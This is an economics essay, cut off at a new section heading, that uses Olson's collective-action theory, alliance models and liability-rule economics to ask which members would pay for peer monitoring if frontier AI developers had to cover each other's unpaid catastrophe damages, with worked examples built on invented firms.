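# Unequal Members in Shared-Liability Groups: Who Pays for Monitoring, and Would It Work Among Frontier AI Developers?

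## The proposal to make AI developers liable for each other, and the problem of unequal size

A shared-liability group is a set of firms that must, by law or contract, pay for losses that any one of them causes. In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Ben Gil Friedman (2025) proposed creating one among frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. If one developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all the damage, the others would have to pay the rest. Friedman expects this shared liability to lead developers to monitor each other. He modeled the proposal on state insurance guaranty associations, through which surviving insurers cover the unpaid claims of an insolvent one (Abramson, Sastry and colleagues, 2025, *Insurance Guaranty Funds*).

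But the developers are far from equal. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that the largest member of a small group with a shared interest tends to pay for most of what the whole group enjoys, while the smaller members free-ride, sharing the benefit and leaving the cost to others. If that holds for AI developers, one company might end up policing the industry at its own expense, or nobody might police it.

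### Why a developer that cannot pay takes too little care

A firm is judgment-proof when it cannot pay the full damages a court could hold it liable for. Shavell (1986) gave the standard analysis of this problem in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. He pointed out that someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that brings a $100,000 liability exactly like one that brings a $30,000 liability, because either would take everything they have.

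Suppose a firm spends *x* on care, and an accident costing *L* then happens with probability *p(x)*, which falls as *x* rises. The efficient level of care minimises *x + p(x)L*, the cost of care plus the expected harm. But a firm with assets *y*, smaller than *L*, can lose only *y*. If it cares only about expected money, it minimises *x + p(x)y*, so it spends too little on care. A firm whose assets equal a tenth of the possible harm will stop when one more dollar of care would still prevent ten dollars of expected harm. Shavell also showed that a firm under strict liability (liability regardless of fault) takes no care at all if its assets are below some level.

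For AI, the gap between *y* and *L* could be enormous. Friedman's reference points are Hurricane Katrina, which caused about $125 billion of damage, and the coronavirus pandemic, which by one estimate cost the United States $16 trillion.

Ordinary insurance does not close the gap by itself. Shavell calculated that if the person with $30,000 bought cover for the full $100,000, 70% of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. A buyer who is indifferent to risk itself will therefore buy no cover, and Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, treats firms as typically indifferent to risk. Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, concludes that governments would have to require developers to buy insurance.

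### How shared liability would lead to monitoring

Friedman would make the other developers cover the residual liability, the part of the loss left unpaid. Each would owe an assessment (its payment toward a loss that another member caused) in proportion to its own riskiness. A formula would approximate riskiness, perhaps using computing power ("compute"), the number of parameters (the numerical values that training adjusts) in the firm's models, and revenue from AI products. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures American bank deposits, uses formulas of this general kind to charge banks. *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, a shorter version of Friedman's proposal, mentions only compute and revenue, so the formula is best read as a sketch.

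In a hypothetical shared-liability group of four developers, Alder, Birch, Cedar and Dogwood, Cedar has $20 billion in assets and a 1% chance each year of causing $200 billion of damage. If the catastrophe happens, Cedar pays its $20 billion and goes bankrupt, leaving $180 billion unpaid. Under the formula, Birch owes half of this, $90 billion, and Alder and Dogwood owe $45 billion each. Each sum is that firm's stake in Cedar's conduct, meaning the amount it expects to lose if Cedar causes a catastrophe. At 1% a year, the expected annual cost is $900 million for Birch and $450 million each for Alder and Dogwood. Without the scheme, all three would owe nothing and the victims would bear the $180 billion.

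Cedar's own incentives have barely changed. It can still lose only $20 billion from its own accident, so by Shavell's reasoning it still takes too little care. The formula does give it some reason to look less risky, since that lowers what it would owe for other firms' accidents. But three other companies would now save money if Cedar became safer, so they have a reason to spend on monitoring, which here means both learning how safely another member operates and getting it to operate more safely. Most of the scheme's deterrent effect on a judgment-proof firm therefore has to come through its peers. If they do nothing, victims recover more money but Cedar remains about as dangerous as before.

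Friedman suggests that the peers could sign safety agreements committing them to certain practices and to third-party audits. The statute would include an antitrust exemption to remove doubt about whether rivals may cooperate in this way. The peers could also develop and share tools for detecting and constraining dangerous AI behaviour. Or they could form a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders, and offer better cover to members with better safety practices. Many of the largest American law firms already belong to mutuals despite competing with each other. Friedman leaves the choice to the companies, arguing that they know more than regulators and can act faster. The companies would also have to settle among themselves who pays.

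One objection is moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when somebody else bears part of the cost. Friedman's main answer is an exhaustion threshold, under which the other developers pay nothing until the firm that caused the harm has spent all it can. He is not fully committed to this, because bankrupting a developer could interrupt valuable safety work or hand its staff and assets to a less scrupulous buyer. A fixed monetary trigger would avoid the bankruptcy, and he suggests treating the peers' payments as loans that the responsible firm must repay. He also argues that any remaining moral hazard would strengthen the incentive to monitor, since a firm that suspects its peers of becoming reckless has more reason to press them to be careful. He seems right about the incentive, but it helps only if the firm can detect the recklessness and has some way to press its peers.

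The scheme also needs courts to find developers liable, as Friedman acknowledges, because there is no residual to share until a court imposes liability. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026) considers tort liability inadequate for governing frontier AI and in some respects perverse, and calls for regulation before harm occurs. Legislators could strengthen liability by adopting the model legislation in the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), which would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. But Shavell found that judgment-proofness weakens care more under strict liability than under a negligence rule, where a firm that takes proper care escapes liability. A strict-liability statute would therefore make it more important to have someone else cover what a firm cannot pay.

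A developer's competitors need not be the ones who monitor it. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, looked to the state as insurer of last resort. In his later article, Trout favours a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, that would cover a few major developers for catastrophic risks, and he suspects that other market-based schemes reinvent insurance. A single insurer could do the monitoring itself and recover the cost through premiums. The developers in Friedman's proposal might reach the same arrangement, but they would first have to agree to pay for it.

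### Olson's exploitation hypothesis

A safer Cedar is a collective good for Alder, Birch and Dogwood, because whoever pays for it cannot keep the others from benefiting. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) worked out how much of such a good each member of a group will buy if it acts alone. A member that receives a fraction *F* of the group's total gain will keep buying until *F* times the extra gain to the group equals the extra cost. It will buy some amount alone if *F* is greater than *C/V*, where *C* is the total cost of that amount and *V* is its total value to the group.

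Suppose an inspection programme costs $400 million a year and halves Cedar's risk, from 1% to 0.5%. It saves Birch $450 million a year in expected assessments, Alder and Dogwood $225 million each, and Cedar $100 million, for a total of $1 billion. Birch's fraction of the gain is 0.45, which exceeds the 0.40 ratio of cost to value, so Birch will buy the programme even if nobody else contributes. Alder and Dogwood, with fractions of 0.225, would not buy it alone, but they benefit when Birch does. Birch ends up $50 million a year better off, and Alder and Dogwood $225 million each.

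Olson described this result as a "systematic tendency for 'exploitation' of the great by the small". This exploitation hypothesis holds that the member with the largest stake bears a disproportionate share of the cost of a shared good. The word "exploitation" is misleading in its everyday sense, and Olson regretted its moral overtones. Birch would be worse off if it stopped monitoring Cedar. It is "exploited" only in the sense that it bears 100% of the cost and receives 45% of the benefit.

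Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member gains enough from a good to provide it alone. This group is privileged only because it is unequal. If the three firms each owed a third of Cedar's unpaid damages, each would save $300 million a year from the programme, and none would spend $400 million on it alone. They would have to organise and split the bill, and Olson thought it was indeterminate whether such an "intermediate" group would get the good. In his theory, then, inequality makes members share the costs less evenly but makes the group more likely to get any of the good.

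The group will still usually get too little monitoring. A further round of inspections might cost $300 million a year and cut Cedar's risk again, to 0.25%. The four firms together would save $500 million, but Birch's share of that would be only $225 million, less than the inspections would cost, so Birch would stop after the first round. This shortfall may matter more for public safety than the unfairness to Birch, particularly since the calculation counts only the members' losses.

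Birch could refuse to monitor until the others contribute, but Olson thought such a threat would rarely be credible, because the largest member suffers most from carrying it out. His basic argument assumes that members act independently. He defended that assumption for groups outside the marketplace partly by noting that their members don't want to eliminate each other. But AI developers who share these costs also compete with each other. Birch might like to slow Cedar down, or might hesitate to give Cedar safety tools that make its products more attractive. The figures above don't account for either possibility.

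Olson also softened the hypothesis. He noted that a member that has already sacrificed a lot of income for the good will value its remaining income more highly, which tends to keep the largest member from bearing the whole burden. In a later dictionary entry, *collective action* (Olson 2008), he restated the claim in terms of the party with the "highest absolute demand" and said that the results become less extreme once one allows for income effects and for private benefits mixed in with the collective ones. The softened hypothesis predicts only that members will tend to share the burden disproportionately.

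### Four meanings of "large"

Olson defines a member's "size" as how much that member benefits from the good. His example is an owner of vast estates, who saves more from a cut in property taxes than the owner of a modest cottage. For an AI developer, "large" could mean at least four things, and the same four invented companies show how a developer can be large in one sense but not in another.

| Developer | Assets | Share of the bill if Cedar fails | Yearly chance of causing a $200 billion catastrophe | Rank in capability |
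|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | $2 trillion | 25% | 0.1% | 3 |
| Birch | $300 billion | 50% | 0.2% | 2 |
| Cedar | $20 billion | none (it is the firm that failed) | 1% | 4 |
| Dogwood | $100 billion | 25% | 0.1% | 1 |

Alder, a conglomerate with a modest AI division, has the most assets. Birch has the most compute and AI revenue, so it has the largest assessment share. Cedar creates the most danger. Dogwood has the best model because its researchers found a more efficient way to train one.

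Under Olson's hypothesis, Birch should pay the most because it has the largest stake. Checking whether the richest company pays most would not test this, since Alder has nearly seven times Birch's assets but half its stake. Assets still limit how much a firm can lose. If Birch had only $30 billion, it could not lose more than that, and halving Cedar's risk would save it $150 million a year instead of $450 million. Assuming that the victims bear the shortfall, no firm would then gain enough to buy the inspection programme alone, and the group would no longer be privileged even though its formula had not changed.

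Friedman's allocation rule is meant to make riskier firms owe a larger share of the assessment. Trout's article separates activity, such as the miles a person drives, from care, such as how cautiously the person drives each mile. Nearly all of Friedman's suggested inputs, including compute, parameter count and revenue, mainly measure activity. A developer that doubled its safety spending while its compute and revenue stayed the same would owe as much as before, unless the formula also included some measure of care. Friedman also warns, in criticising parameter thresholds, that new architectures may reach dangerous capabilities at smaller scales. In that case the formula would understate the danger from a company like Cedar.

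An accurate formula would create a different problem, because the firm with the largest assessment share would also be the most dangerous one. Olson's large member would then be no help in monitoring the group's biggest risk, since it cannot act as its own outside monitor. If Birch were the most likely to cause a catastrophe, only the smaller firms that had to cover its unpaid damages would have a reason to watch it.

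Capability matters for other reasons. A leader (a firm ahead in capability) may be better able to understand what another developer's system can do, whatever its stake. Position in the race may also affect a firm's risk appetite, meaning the probability of catastrophe it accepts for a given competitive gain. Friedman describes developers as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, where each cuts corners for fear that rivals will exploit its caution. He quotes Elon Musk, the head of the developer xAI, saying that after years of "dragging my feet" he had decided it was "pedal to the metal". Shared liability adds a cost to racing without removing the reward for winning, and a leader and a laggard (a firm behind in capability) may weigh the two quite differently. If Cedar believes that a gamble is its only chance of catching Dogwood, it may resist inspections that Dogwood considers ordinary prudence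 and suspect that Dogwood wants them in order to stay ahead.

Two questions therefore need evidence. Would the member with the largest stake pay for the monitoring while the others free-ride? And would differences in risk appetite between leaders and laggards stop mutual policing from working even if someone were willing to pay for it?

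## Economic models of who pays for monitoring

Olson's prediction rests on a calculation that each member makes for itself. Suppose one developer in a shared-liability group is dangerous, and the others can lower its yearly probability of catastrophe by spending on monitoring. Call that probability *p*, the others' total spending *M*, and one member's stake *s*. The member expects to lose *p(M)s* a year, so another dollar of monitoring saves it *s* multiplied by the fall in *p* that the dollar buys. It keeps spending as long as the saving exceeds a dollar, and stops when

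−*p′(M)s* = 1,

where *p′(M)* is the rate at which the probability changes as spending rises. (The rate is negative, hence the minus sign.)

If the first dollars spent on monitoring prevent more harm than later ones, each member stops spending once the group's total reaches a certain level, which is higher for members with larger stakes. The harm prevented depends only on the total, not on who paid. Once the member with the largest stake has raised the total to its own stopping point, the total is already above the other members' stopping points, so they spend nothing.

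### Four firms and one dangerous member

Four invented developers, A, B, C and D, have assets of $300 billion, $100 billion, $40 billion and $20 billion. Their assessment weights, which determine how they divide a residual, are 60, 25, 10 and 5. The richest firm also has the largest weight, unlike in the earlier example of Alder and Birch. Any of the four could cause a loss of $350 billion.

If D causes a catastrophe, it pays $20 billion, and A, B and C split the remaining $330 billion in the ratio 60:25:10. A therefore owes about $208 billion, B $87 billion and C $35 billion. Cutting D's yearly probability of catastrophe by one percentage point is worth $2.08 billion a year to A, $0.87 billion to B and $0.35 billion to C, or $3.3 billion in total.

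Suppose D's probability starts at 2% and monitoring reduces it to 2%/(1 + *M*), where *M* is total spending on monitoring in billions of dollars a year. The first billion halves the risk, and each further billion reduces it by less. A would keep spending until the total reached $1.04 billion, and B until it reached $0.32 billion. C would not start, because even its first dollar would save it only about 69 cents. A therefore spends $1.04 billion, B and C spend nothing, and D's risk falls to just under 1%. If the three firms acted as one, they would spend $1.57 billion and reduce the risk to 0.78%. The group therefore gets only about two-thirds of the monitoring that would be best for it.

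Monitoring may also be a programme that firms must buy whole or not at all. If a one-point cut in D's risk costs $1.5 billion, A will buy it alone and gain a net $0.58 billion. If it costs $2.5 billion, no firm will buy it alone, although the three would together save $3.3 billion. In Olson's terms, the group is privileged only at the lower price.

### The alliance model

Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, worked out this reasoning for countries in a military alliance. In their simplest case, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis can buy military forces at the same cost, but Big Atlantis values them more. Each would buy some forces if it were alone. In an alliance, Big Atlantis still buys as much as it would have alone, which is already more than Little Atlantis wants, so Little Atlantis buys none.

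This extreme result ignores income effects, the growing reluctance to give up more that led Olson to soften his hypothesis. With income effects, Little Atlantis treats its free protection like extra income and may spend some of it on defence. The burden becomes less lopsided, but still not proportional. To show why, Olson and Zeckhauser supposed that Big Atlantis has twice the population of Little Atlantis, is otherwise identical, and spends twice as much. Each citizen then gives up the same amount and enjoys the same protection, so Big Atlantis as a whole values another unit of defence twice as highly. But that unit costs the same in either country, so Big Atlantis will want to buy more, or Little Atlantis less, and the proportional split will not last.

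I expect companies with easy access to finance to be closer to the extreme version, because a developer that can borrow freely at a steady rate has little reason to value its remaining dollars more after spending a billion. Income effects would be stronger for a developer that is short of money for compute.

The one case in which the model predicts no skew is an all-out war, when a country may want so much defence that it won't cut its own effort as an ally adds more. Britain, for example, maintained its war effort between 1941 and 1944 while American forces grew. Something similar might apply to developers that fear ruin. A catastrophe at D would cost B and C each about 87% of their assets, and A 69%, so the smaller firms might value D's safety at more than their expected savings. But to match A's willingness to pay, B would have to value each dollar of avoided loss about 2.4 times as highly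 as A does, and C six times as highly.

Even in these exceptions, the total provided still falls short of what would be best for the group. To correct this, Olson and Zeckhauser proposed that members share the cost of each additional unit in the same proportions as they share its benefits. NATO did roughly this when it paid for common supply depots and pipelines by negotiated percentages.

A shared-liability group could set these percentages using its assessment weights, which already determine how A, B and C share the benefit of a safer D. For the $2.5 billion programme to inspect D, A would pay $1.58 billion, B $0.66 billion and C $0.26 billion. Each would gain more than it paid, and the group would buy a programme that no member would buy alone. I think this is the most useful part of the model for anyone drafting the statute. However, the members must accept the rule, or a legislature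 must impose it, before they start waiting for A to pay.

A could not easily force such a rule on the others by bargaining. Olson and Zeckhauser noted that signing an alliance treaty deprives a large country of its strongest threat, leaving an uncooperative ally undefended. A statute that obliges A to cover D's residual would have a similar effect. A large member also has relatively little to gain from bargaining. If A could extract everything that C gains by free riding on A's $1.5 billion programme, it would collect $0.35 billion, less than a quarter of what it spends.

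But these arguments come from the study of alliances, and Olson and Zeckhauser warned that strategic reactions can matter much more in small groups of firms. A developer that would gain from a rival's bankruptcy might threaten to withdraw its monitoring because it expects the smaller firms to suffer first. The model doesn't predict what would happen after such a threat.

It does suggest that mistrust could sometimes increase monitoring. Allies keep larger forces partly because they fear one another, and those forces add to the common defence. Likewise, B might pay to inspect D because it hopes to learn how D trains its models, or because it can use the inspection tools on its own models. These private benefits would make the burden less uneven, but they would also give D a good reason to keep B's inspectors out.

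### The largest member is the least watched

If A causes the catastrophe instead, it can pay $300 billion of the $350 billion loss, leaving only $50 billion for the others. B would owe $31 billion, C $12.5 billion and D about $6 billion. The table shows what a one-percentage-point cut in each firm's yearly probability of catastrophe would be worth, in billions of dollars a year.

| Firm that becomes safer | Worth to the firm itself | To A | To B | To C | To D | To the other three together |
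|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.00 | – | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.50 |
| B | 1.00 | 2.00 | – | 0.33 | 0.17 | 2.50 |
| C | 0.40 | 2.07 | 0.86 | – | 0.17 | 3.10 |
| D | 0.20 | 2.08 | 0.87 | 0.35 | – | 3.30 |

A would pay for a $1.5 billion programme to inspect D, but nobody would pay for the same programme to inspect A, because B, C and D together would gain only a third of its cost. If those three acted separately, none would buy even a $0.4 billion programme, since B, which would save the most, would save only $0.31 billion. If they pooled their money, the cheaper programme would be worth buying. Olson and Zeckhauser suggested a union of NATO's smaller members on much the same grounds, that partners who act as one take account of all their benefits.

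This pattern follows from the scheme's design. As long as the other members can pay, their combined stake in a firm equals the total loss minus that firm's own assets, so they always have the least incentive to monitor the richest firm. The assessment weights only affect which peers have the largest stake. If the loss were below $300 billion, A could cover all of it, and the other members would have no financial reason to monitor A.

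A has the strongest reason to watch itself, which makes this less alarming. By Shavell's reasoning, A will take precautions until another dollar of care would prevent only $1.17 of expected harm. D, with $20 billion to lose, will stop when another dollar would still prevent $17.50. Peer monitoring is therefore strongest for the firms with the least incentive of their own to take care, as Friedman's proposal intends.

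However, A's financial stake protects the public only to the extent that A understands its own systems. Suppose a precaution would cut A's risk by one percentage point, but A's engineers believe it would cut the risk by only a twentieth of a point. A will value the precaution at $150 million a year instead of $3 billion, and may not take it. An outside inspector could catch such a mistake, but the other members have little reason to pay for an inspector. If A is also the leader in capability, the group's most advanced systems will get the least outside scrutiny. A shared-liability group may therefore need a regulator or an insurer to inspect its largest member, even if peer monitoring works well for the rest.

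### Moving money or liability between members

Legislators who don't want A to pay for most of the monitoring might try to change this by moving money between members. Warr (1983), in *The Private Provision of a Public Good Is Independent of the Distribution of Income*, proved that, under certain conditions, this would not change the total amount of monitoring.

In Warr's model each person divides an income between private goods and contributions to one public good, and cares how much of the public good exists but not who paid for it. Let *G* be total spending on the public good, *gᵢ* person *i*'s contribution, and *yᵢ* that person's income. For someone who contributes, the preferred amount of private spending depends only on *G* (and on prices, which stay fixed here), so it can be written *cᵢ(G)*. Each contributor's budget is then *yᵢ* = *cᵢ(G)* + *gᵢ*. Adding up the budgets gives

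*Y* = Σ*cᵢ(G)* + *G*,

where *Y* is the group's combined income. The individual incomes have disappeared from the equation, so *G* depends on how much the group has in total and not on who has it.

If A spends $900 million a year on monitoring D, B spends $300 million, and a levy moves $100 million from A to B, then A will spend $100 million less on monitoring and B will spend $100 million more. The total stays at $1.2 billion, and each firm has as much left for other purposes as before.

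This neutrality result holds only if everyone who gains or loses money is already contributing and nobody loses more than they contribute. Warr also found that it doesn't extend directly to several public goods, and monitoring three different rivals might well count as several. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986), in *On the Private Provision of Public Goods*, generalised the result and showed that larger transfers change the total because they change who contributes. If a levy took $400 million from B and gave it to A, B could withdraw only the $300 million it was spending. A would have more money and be the only contributor, and in this model total spending would rise.

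Inequality can therefore increase the supply of a public good. De Meza, Itaya and Myles (1997), in *In Praise of Inequality*, proved that society can be better off when inequality is so great that only the rich contribute. Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2019), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, describe a related result by Cornes and Sandler, in which three people share a public good and only one pays for it. If the other two each give that person a dollar, the payer has two more dollars and buys more of the good. All three gain if the extra amount is worth more than a dollar to each giver.

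B and C would benefit from giving A money only if A has income effects, meaning that it would buy more monitoring if it were richer. A firm that values every dollar equally has already bought all the monitoring it wants, and would keep the money. B and C would do better to pay a percentage of the cost of each additional inspection, which lowers the price that A faces. Faias and colleagues cite work by Varian showing that, with two contributors, such subsidies can leave both better off.

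Neutrality also doesn't reliably predict what would happen if legislators changed the assessment weights, because new weights would change the members' stakes as well as their incomes. Suppose A, B and C each owed a third of D's residual, or $110 billion. B and C could lose only the $100 billion and $40 billion they own, so victims would bear the shortfall. Under the monitoring formula used above, A would stop paying once total spending reached $0.48 billion, less than half the $1.04 billion it spent when it owed the largest share. B would stop at a total of $0.41 billion and C would not start, so A would still be the only payer. D's risk would be 1.35% instead of just under 1%. The more equal formula, though it might look fairer, would therefore leave the public less safe unless the firms also agreed to share the cost of monitoring. If A instead gave D $10 billion, the residual would fall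 to $320 billion and all three peers would have slightly less reason to monitor D.

The same logic applies to public money. If a government spent $500 million a year on inspecting D, and its inspections were as good as A's, A would cut its own spending by $500 million and D would be no safer. Economists call this crowding out. Barbieri and Malueg found that the displacement can be larger or smaller than one for one when contributors don't know each other's incomes. To make D safer, public inspectors would have to spend more than A would have spent anyway, or do things A cannot, such as compelling D to hand over documents.

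These exact results assume that people care about their own contributions only through the total. In *On the Voluntary and Involuntary Provision of Public Goods* (1986), the economist B. Douglas Bernheim argued that this assumption has "untenable implications". In experiments, the predictions about group totals have held up better than those about individuals. *Income Redistribution and Public Good Provision* reports an experiment in which unexpected transfers left total contributions unchanged, as Warr predicted, although individuals adjusted less than predicted. *The Voluntary Provision of Public Goods under Varying Income Distributions* (Chan, Mestelman and colleagues, 1996) found that groups behaved as the model of Bergstrom, Blume and Varian predicts, but that poorer participants contributed more than predicted and richer ones less. If the same holds for shared-liability groups, predictions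 about how much monitoring takes place would be more reliable than predictions about who pays for it.

### Inspections, shared tools and common safeguards

The models so far count every dollar of monitoring equally, whoever spends it. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot*, pointed out that contributions to a public good can combine in other ways. Under the usual summation rule, the group gets the total of its members' contributions. Under a weakest-link rule it gets only the smallest contribution, and under a best-shot rule only the largest. Monitoring AI developers could involve all three.

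Hours of inspection roughly fit the summation rule. If A and B both send people to test D's models, their work adds up, except where it is duplicated. The earlier results then apply, and A pays for most or all of the inspection.

A method for detecting deception in AI models is closer to best-shot, because once A has built a good one, a worse one from C adds little. Free-riding should therefore be especially common, but the largest member is less certain to pay. Suppose a detection tool costs $0.8 billion a year and would cut D's risk by one point. A would save $2.08 billion and B $0.87 billion, so either would build the tool if it knew the other wouldn't, but both would prefer to wait. A has more to lose from waiting, which might make it the natural volunteer but also gives B a reason to hold out.

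The incentives are different for a tool that works on every member. If it cut all four firms' risks by one point, it would be worth $9.15 billion a year to A, $3.04 billion to B, $1.21 billion to C and $0.60 billion to D. A's total includes $3 billion from reducing its own risk. So A might pay for a very expensive tool and use it on itself, which would partly make up for the other firms' lack of interest in monitoring A. I think this makes shared tools more promising than inspections as a form of peer monitoring, at least if A is willing to believe its own tool's results.

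Some safeguards follow the weakest-link rule. Suppose someone who wants help with a biological weapon will go to whichever developer screens its customers least carefully. Better screening at A then achieves nothing if D's remains poor. Suppose also that each firm must spend $0.5 billion a year to raise the common standard. The values for D in the table are a rough guide to what each would save. A and B would each save more than $0.5 billion, so they would be willing to pay. C would save only $0.35 billion and D $0.20 billion, so both would refuse, and any spending by A and B would be wasted.

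Members free-ride less in this case, since none of them benefits from a standard it doesn't meet itself. Harrison and Hirshleifer, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, predicted the least free-riding for weakest-link goods and the most for best-shot goods, and their experimental results matched. But the members with the smallest stakes can hold down the standard for the whole group. A could solve this by covering the shortfalls of C and D, about $0.45 billion in total. It would then spend $0.95 billion in all and save $2.08 billion. Olson's large member might therefore pay for smaller firms' precautions as well as for inspectors to watch them.

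Members may also differ in how much they learn from each dollar of monitoring. A firm's willingness to pay depends on its stake multiplied by the risk reduction it gets per dollar. A's stake in D is 2.4 times B's, so B would have the stronger reason to pay if its inspectors reduced risk by more than 2.4 times as much per dollar as A's. Olson and Zeckhauser doubted that cost differences would overturn their result for alliances. Countries differ greatly in how they value defence, and they saw no reason to expect costs to vary systematically with those valuations.

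Experience with very capable models helps in judging other very capable models, and the firms that have it will often be the ones with the most compute and therefore the largest weights in the group. This would reinforce A's role as the monitor of D and further weaken the monitoring of A. B started with a stake of only $0.31 billion per point, and if its staff can find only half as many problems per dollar in A's systems as an expert could, it will pay at most half as much for a given inspection. An independent auditor with the right expertise could help, but someone would still have to pay it, and A would have to give it access. A technical leader with modest revenue, however, might be very good at inspecting its rivals but have little financial reason to do so.

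### When concentrated stakes produce more monitoring

A gains by buying the $1.5 billion programme for D even if nobody else contributes, as Birch did in the earlier example. This doesn't settle whether A would choose to belong to the group. If the public mainly wants D to be safe, A's complaint that B and C pay nothing is not a strong objection to the scheme.

Competition weakens the argument. A's net gain is $0.58 billion, while B gains $0.87 billion without spending anything, so A falls behind B. The other three firms together gain $1.42 billion from A's programme, including D's own savings. If A counts each dollar its rivals gain as a loss of more than about 41 cents to itself, it will not buy the programme. I don't know the right figure for AI developers. It could be substantial where they are bidding for the same chips and researchers, and much lower where their products hardly compete.

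Small groups also don't always do better than large ones. *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action* (Oliver and Marwell, 1988) showed that the effect of group size depends on whether the cost of a good rises with the number of people who share it. If it doesn't, a large group is more likely to include someone who will pay for it. In one of the paper's examples, one person in a hundred is willing and able to buy a network connection for everyone. A group of ten then has about a 10% chance of getting the connection, and a group of a hundred has about a 60% chance.

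They also found that unequal groups need fewer contributors. If everyone would give $5 towards a $125 software package, buying it takes 25 people. If the average is still $5 but some would give more and others less, the 20 most willing people out of a hundred may be enough, or 15 if a few would give much more. This supports Olson's view that inequality helps a group act.

The result about group size transfers less well. Inspecting D costs the same however many peers it has, but a larger group divides D's residual among more firms. Suppose a fifth developer, E, joins with the same weight as A. A's assessment if D failed would drop from $208 billion to $128 billion, so a one-point cut in D's risk would be worth $1.28 billion a year to A, and the same to E. Neither would pay for the $1.5 billion programme alone, as A would have done before E joined. E may also be dangerous, which would add to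 the monitoring needed.

How quickly the cost of monitoring rises also matters. Esteban and Ray (2001), in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*, modelled groups that compete for a prize by contributing effort. They found that a larger group is more likely to win if each member's marginal cost rises at least in proportion to its effort (an elasticity of one or more), even if the members have to divide the prize. A large group can then spread the work so that no member reaches the level of effort where marginal cost is highest.

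Esteban and Ray assumed that the members of a group are identical, and deliberately set aside the possibility that one of them would pay for everything, so their theorem doesn't directly show whether concentrated stakes help. But a simple calculation gives the same threshold for unequal stakes. Suppose each unit of monitoring reduces D's risk by the same amount, and each firm's marginal cost doubles when its monitoring doubles, perhaps because it has to take increasingly valuable researchers off other projects. Each firm will then monitor in proportion to its stake, so A supplies 63% of the monitoring, B 26% and C 11%. A's share of the cost is higher, at 83%, because a firm's total cost rises with the square of the monitoring it supplies.

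Here A still bears a disproportionate share, as Olson predicted, but all three firms take part, and total monitoring would be the same if their stakes were equal. Equal stakes would produce more monitoring than concentrated ones if marginal cost rose more steeply than this, and less if it rose less steeply.

Esteban and Ray expected steeply rising costs to matter less for wealthy groups that can contribute money instead of time. That would put large AI developers closer to the case where A pays for everything and its large stake increases total monitoring. But skilled inspectors are harder to get than money, and A cannot keep reassigning its best researchers to D without damaging its own work. If monitoring depends mainly on such people, B and C are more likely to contribute some of their own, and increasing A's stake would do less to improve D's safety.

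## Economic models of wealth, insolvency and exit

In the four-firm example so far, A, B, C and D can all pay their assessments, and all four belong to the group. Unequal wealth makes both assumptions doubtful, because a firm can't pay more than it owns, and a rich firm that has to cover the failures of poorer ones may prefer to leave.

### When a member cannot pay its assessment

If D caused a loss of $350 billion, the other members could barely pay. At $400 billion, B and C would owe everything they have, and at about $495 billion, so would A.

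Beyond that point, a worse catastrophe costs the members nothing extra. Cutting D's yearly risk by one percentage point is worth $3 billion to A, $1 billion to B and $0.4 billion to C, whether D's catastrophe would do $500 billion or $5 trillion of damage. The same cut is worth $5 billion to the public in the first case and $50 billion in the second. The members' incentive to monitor therefore falls furthest short of the public benefit for the largest catastrophes.

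The liability rule also determines who bears what the smaller members can't pay. If D causes a $450 billion loss, B and C together fall $18 billion short of what they owe. Under pro rata liability, where each member owes only its own share, A pays $272 billion and the victims bear the shortfall. Under joint and several liability, where claimants can recover the whole amount from any member able to pay, A covers the shortfall and pays $290 billion.

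Joint and several liability can backfire, although it seems better for both victims and safety because it leaves more of the loss with a firm that could have helped to prevent it. In *Joint Tortfeasors*, Kornhauser and Revesz (1998) summarise their 1990 model of two firms, Row and Column, that dump hazardous waste at the same landfill. Row has no assets, so liability doesn't deter it, and it dumps until more dumping would bring it no benefit. If Column is rich, joint and several liability makes it pay for the whole clean-up, so it dumps less than it would if it owed only a share in proportion to its own waste.

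If Column is less rich, it may take no care at all. Suppose the clean-up will cost $150 million if both firms dump freely, and $80 million if Column cuts its dumping to a third of Row's. Cutting back would also cost Column's owners $20 million in profits. With plenty of assets, Column would cut back, because it would lose $100 million in total rather than $150 million. But if it has only $90 million available to pay claims, it would dump freely, because it could lose no more than $90 million by doing so. Under pro rata liability, the same firm would owe a quarter of the smaller bill or half of the larger one. It would then cut back, because that would cost it $40 million, including the lost profits, while dumping freely would cost it $75 million.

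Kornhauser and Revesz call this a "domino" effect because Row's insolvency leads Column to behave as if it were insolvent too. They conclude that the better liability rule depends on how much the solvent firm owns.

Both firms at the landfill contribute to the same harm, whereas one AI developer in a shared-liability group could cause a catastrophe by itself. Among developers, the domino effect would therefore mostly occur after a catastrophe. Once B has paid $87 billion for D's catastrophe, it has only about $13 billion left to lose if it causes one itself. By Shavell's reasoning, B would have taken precautions before that payment until another dollar of care prevented only $3.50 of expected harm. After the payment, it would stop when another dollar would still prevent about $27. The surviving developers would be less careful just after the public had learned how dangerous the technology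 was. Before any catastrophe the effect is small, since a 1% yearly chance of each rival failing reduces B's expected assets by only about 2%.

The solvent party may also pay less than lawyers usually assume. In one of Kornhauser and Revesz's examples, a plaintiff claims $100 from two equally at-fault defendants, Row and Column, with an independent 50% chance of winning against each. If both can pay in full, each expects to pay $37.50. If Row has only $40, its expected payment falls by $17.50, but Column's rises by only $2.50. The plaintiff bears the other $15, mainly because it may win against Row alone and collect only $40.

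A shared-liability statute would probably put more of the burden on the solvent members, because a single finding against D would oblige all of them to pay. D also has nothing to gain from disputing damages above the $20 billion it owns, so its peers would want control of the legal defence as well as access to its laboratories.

### Watching each other's wealth

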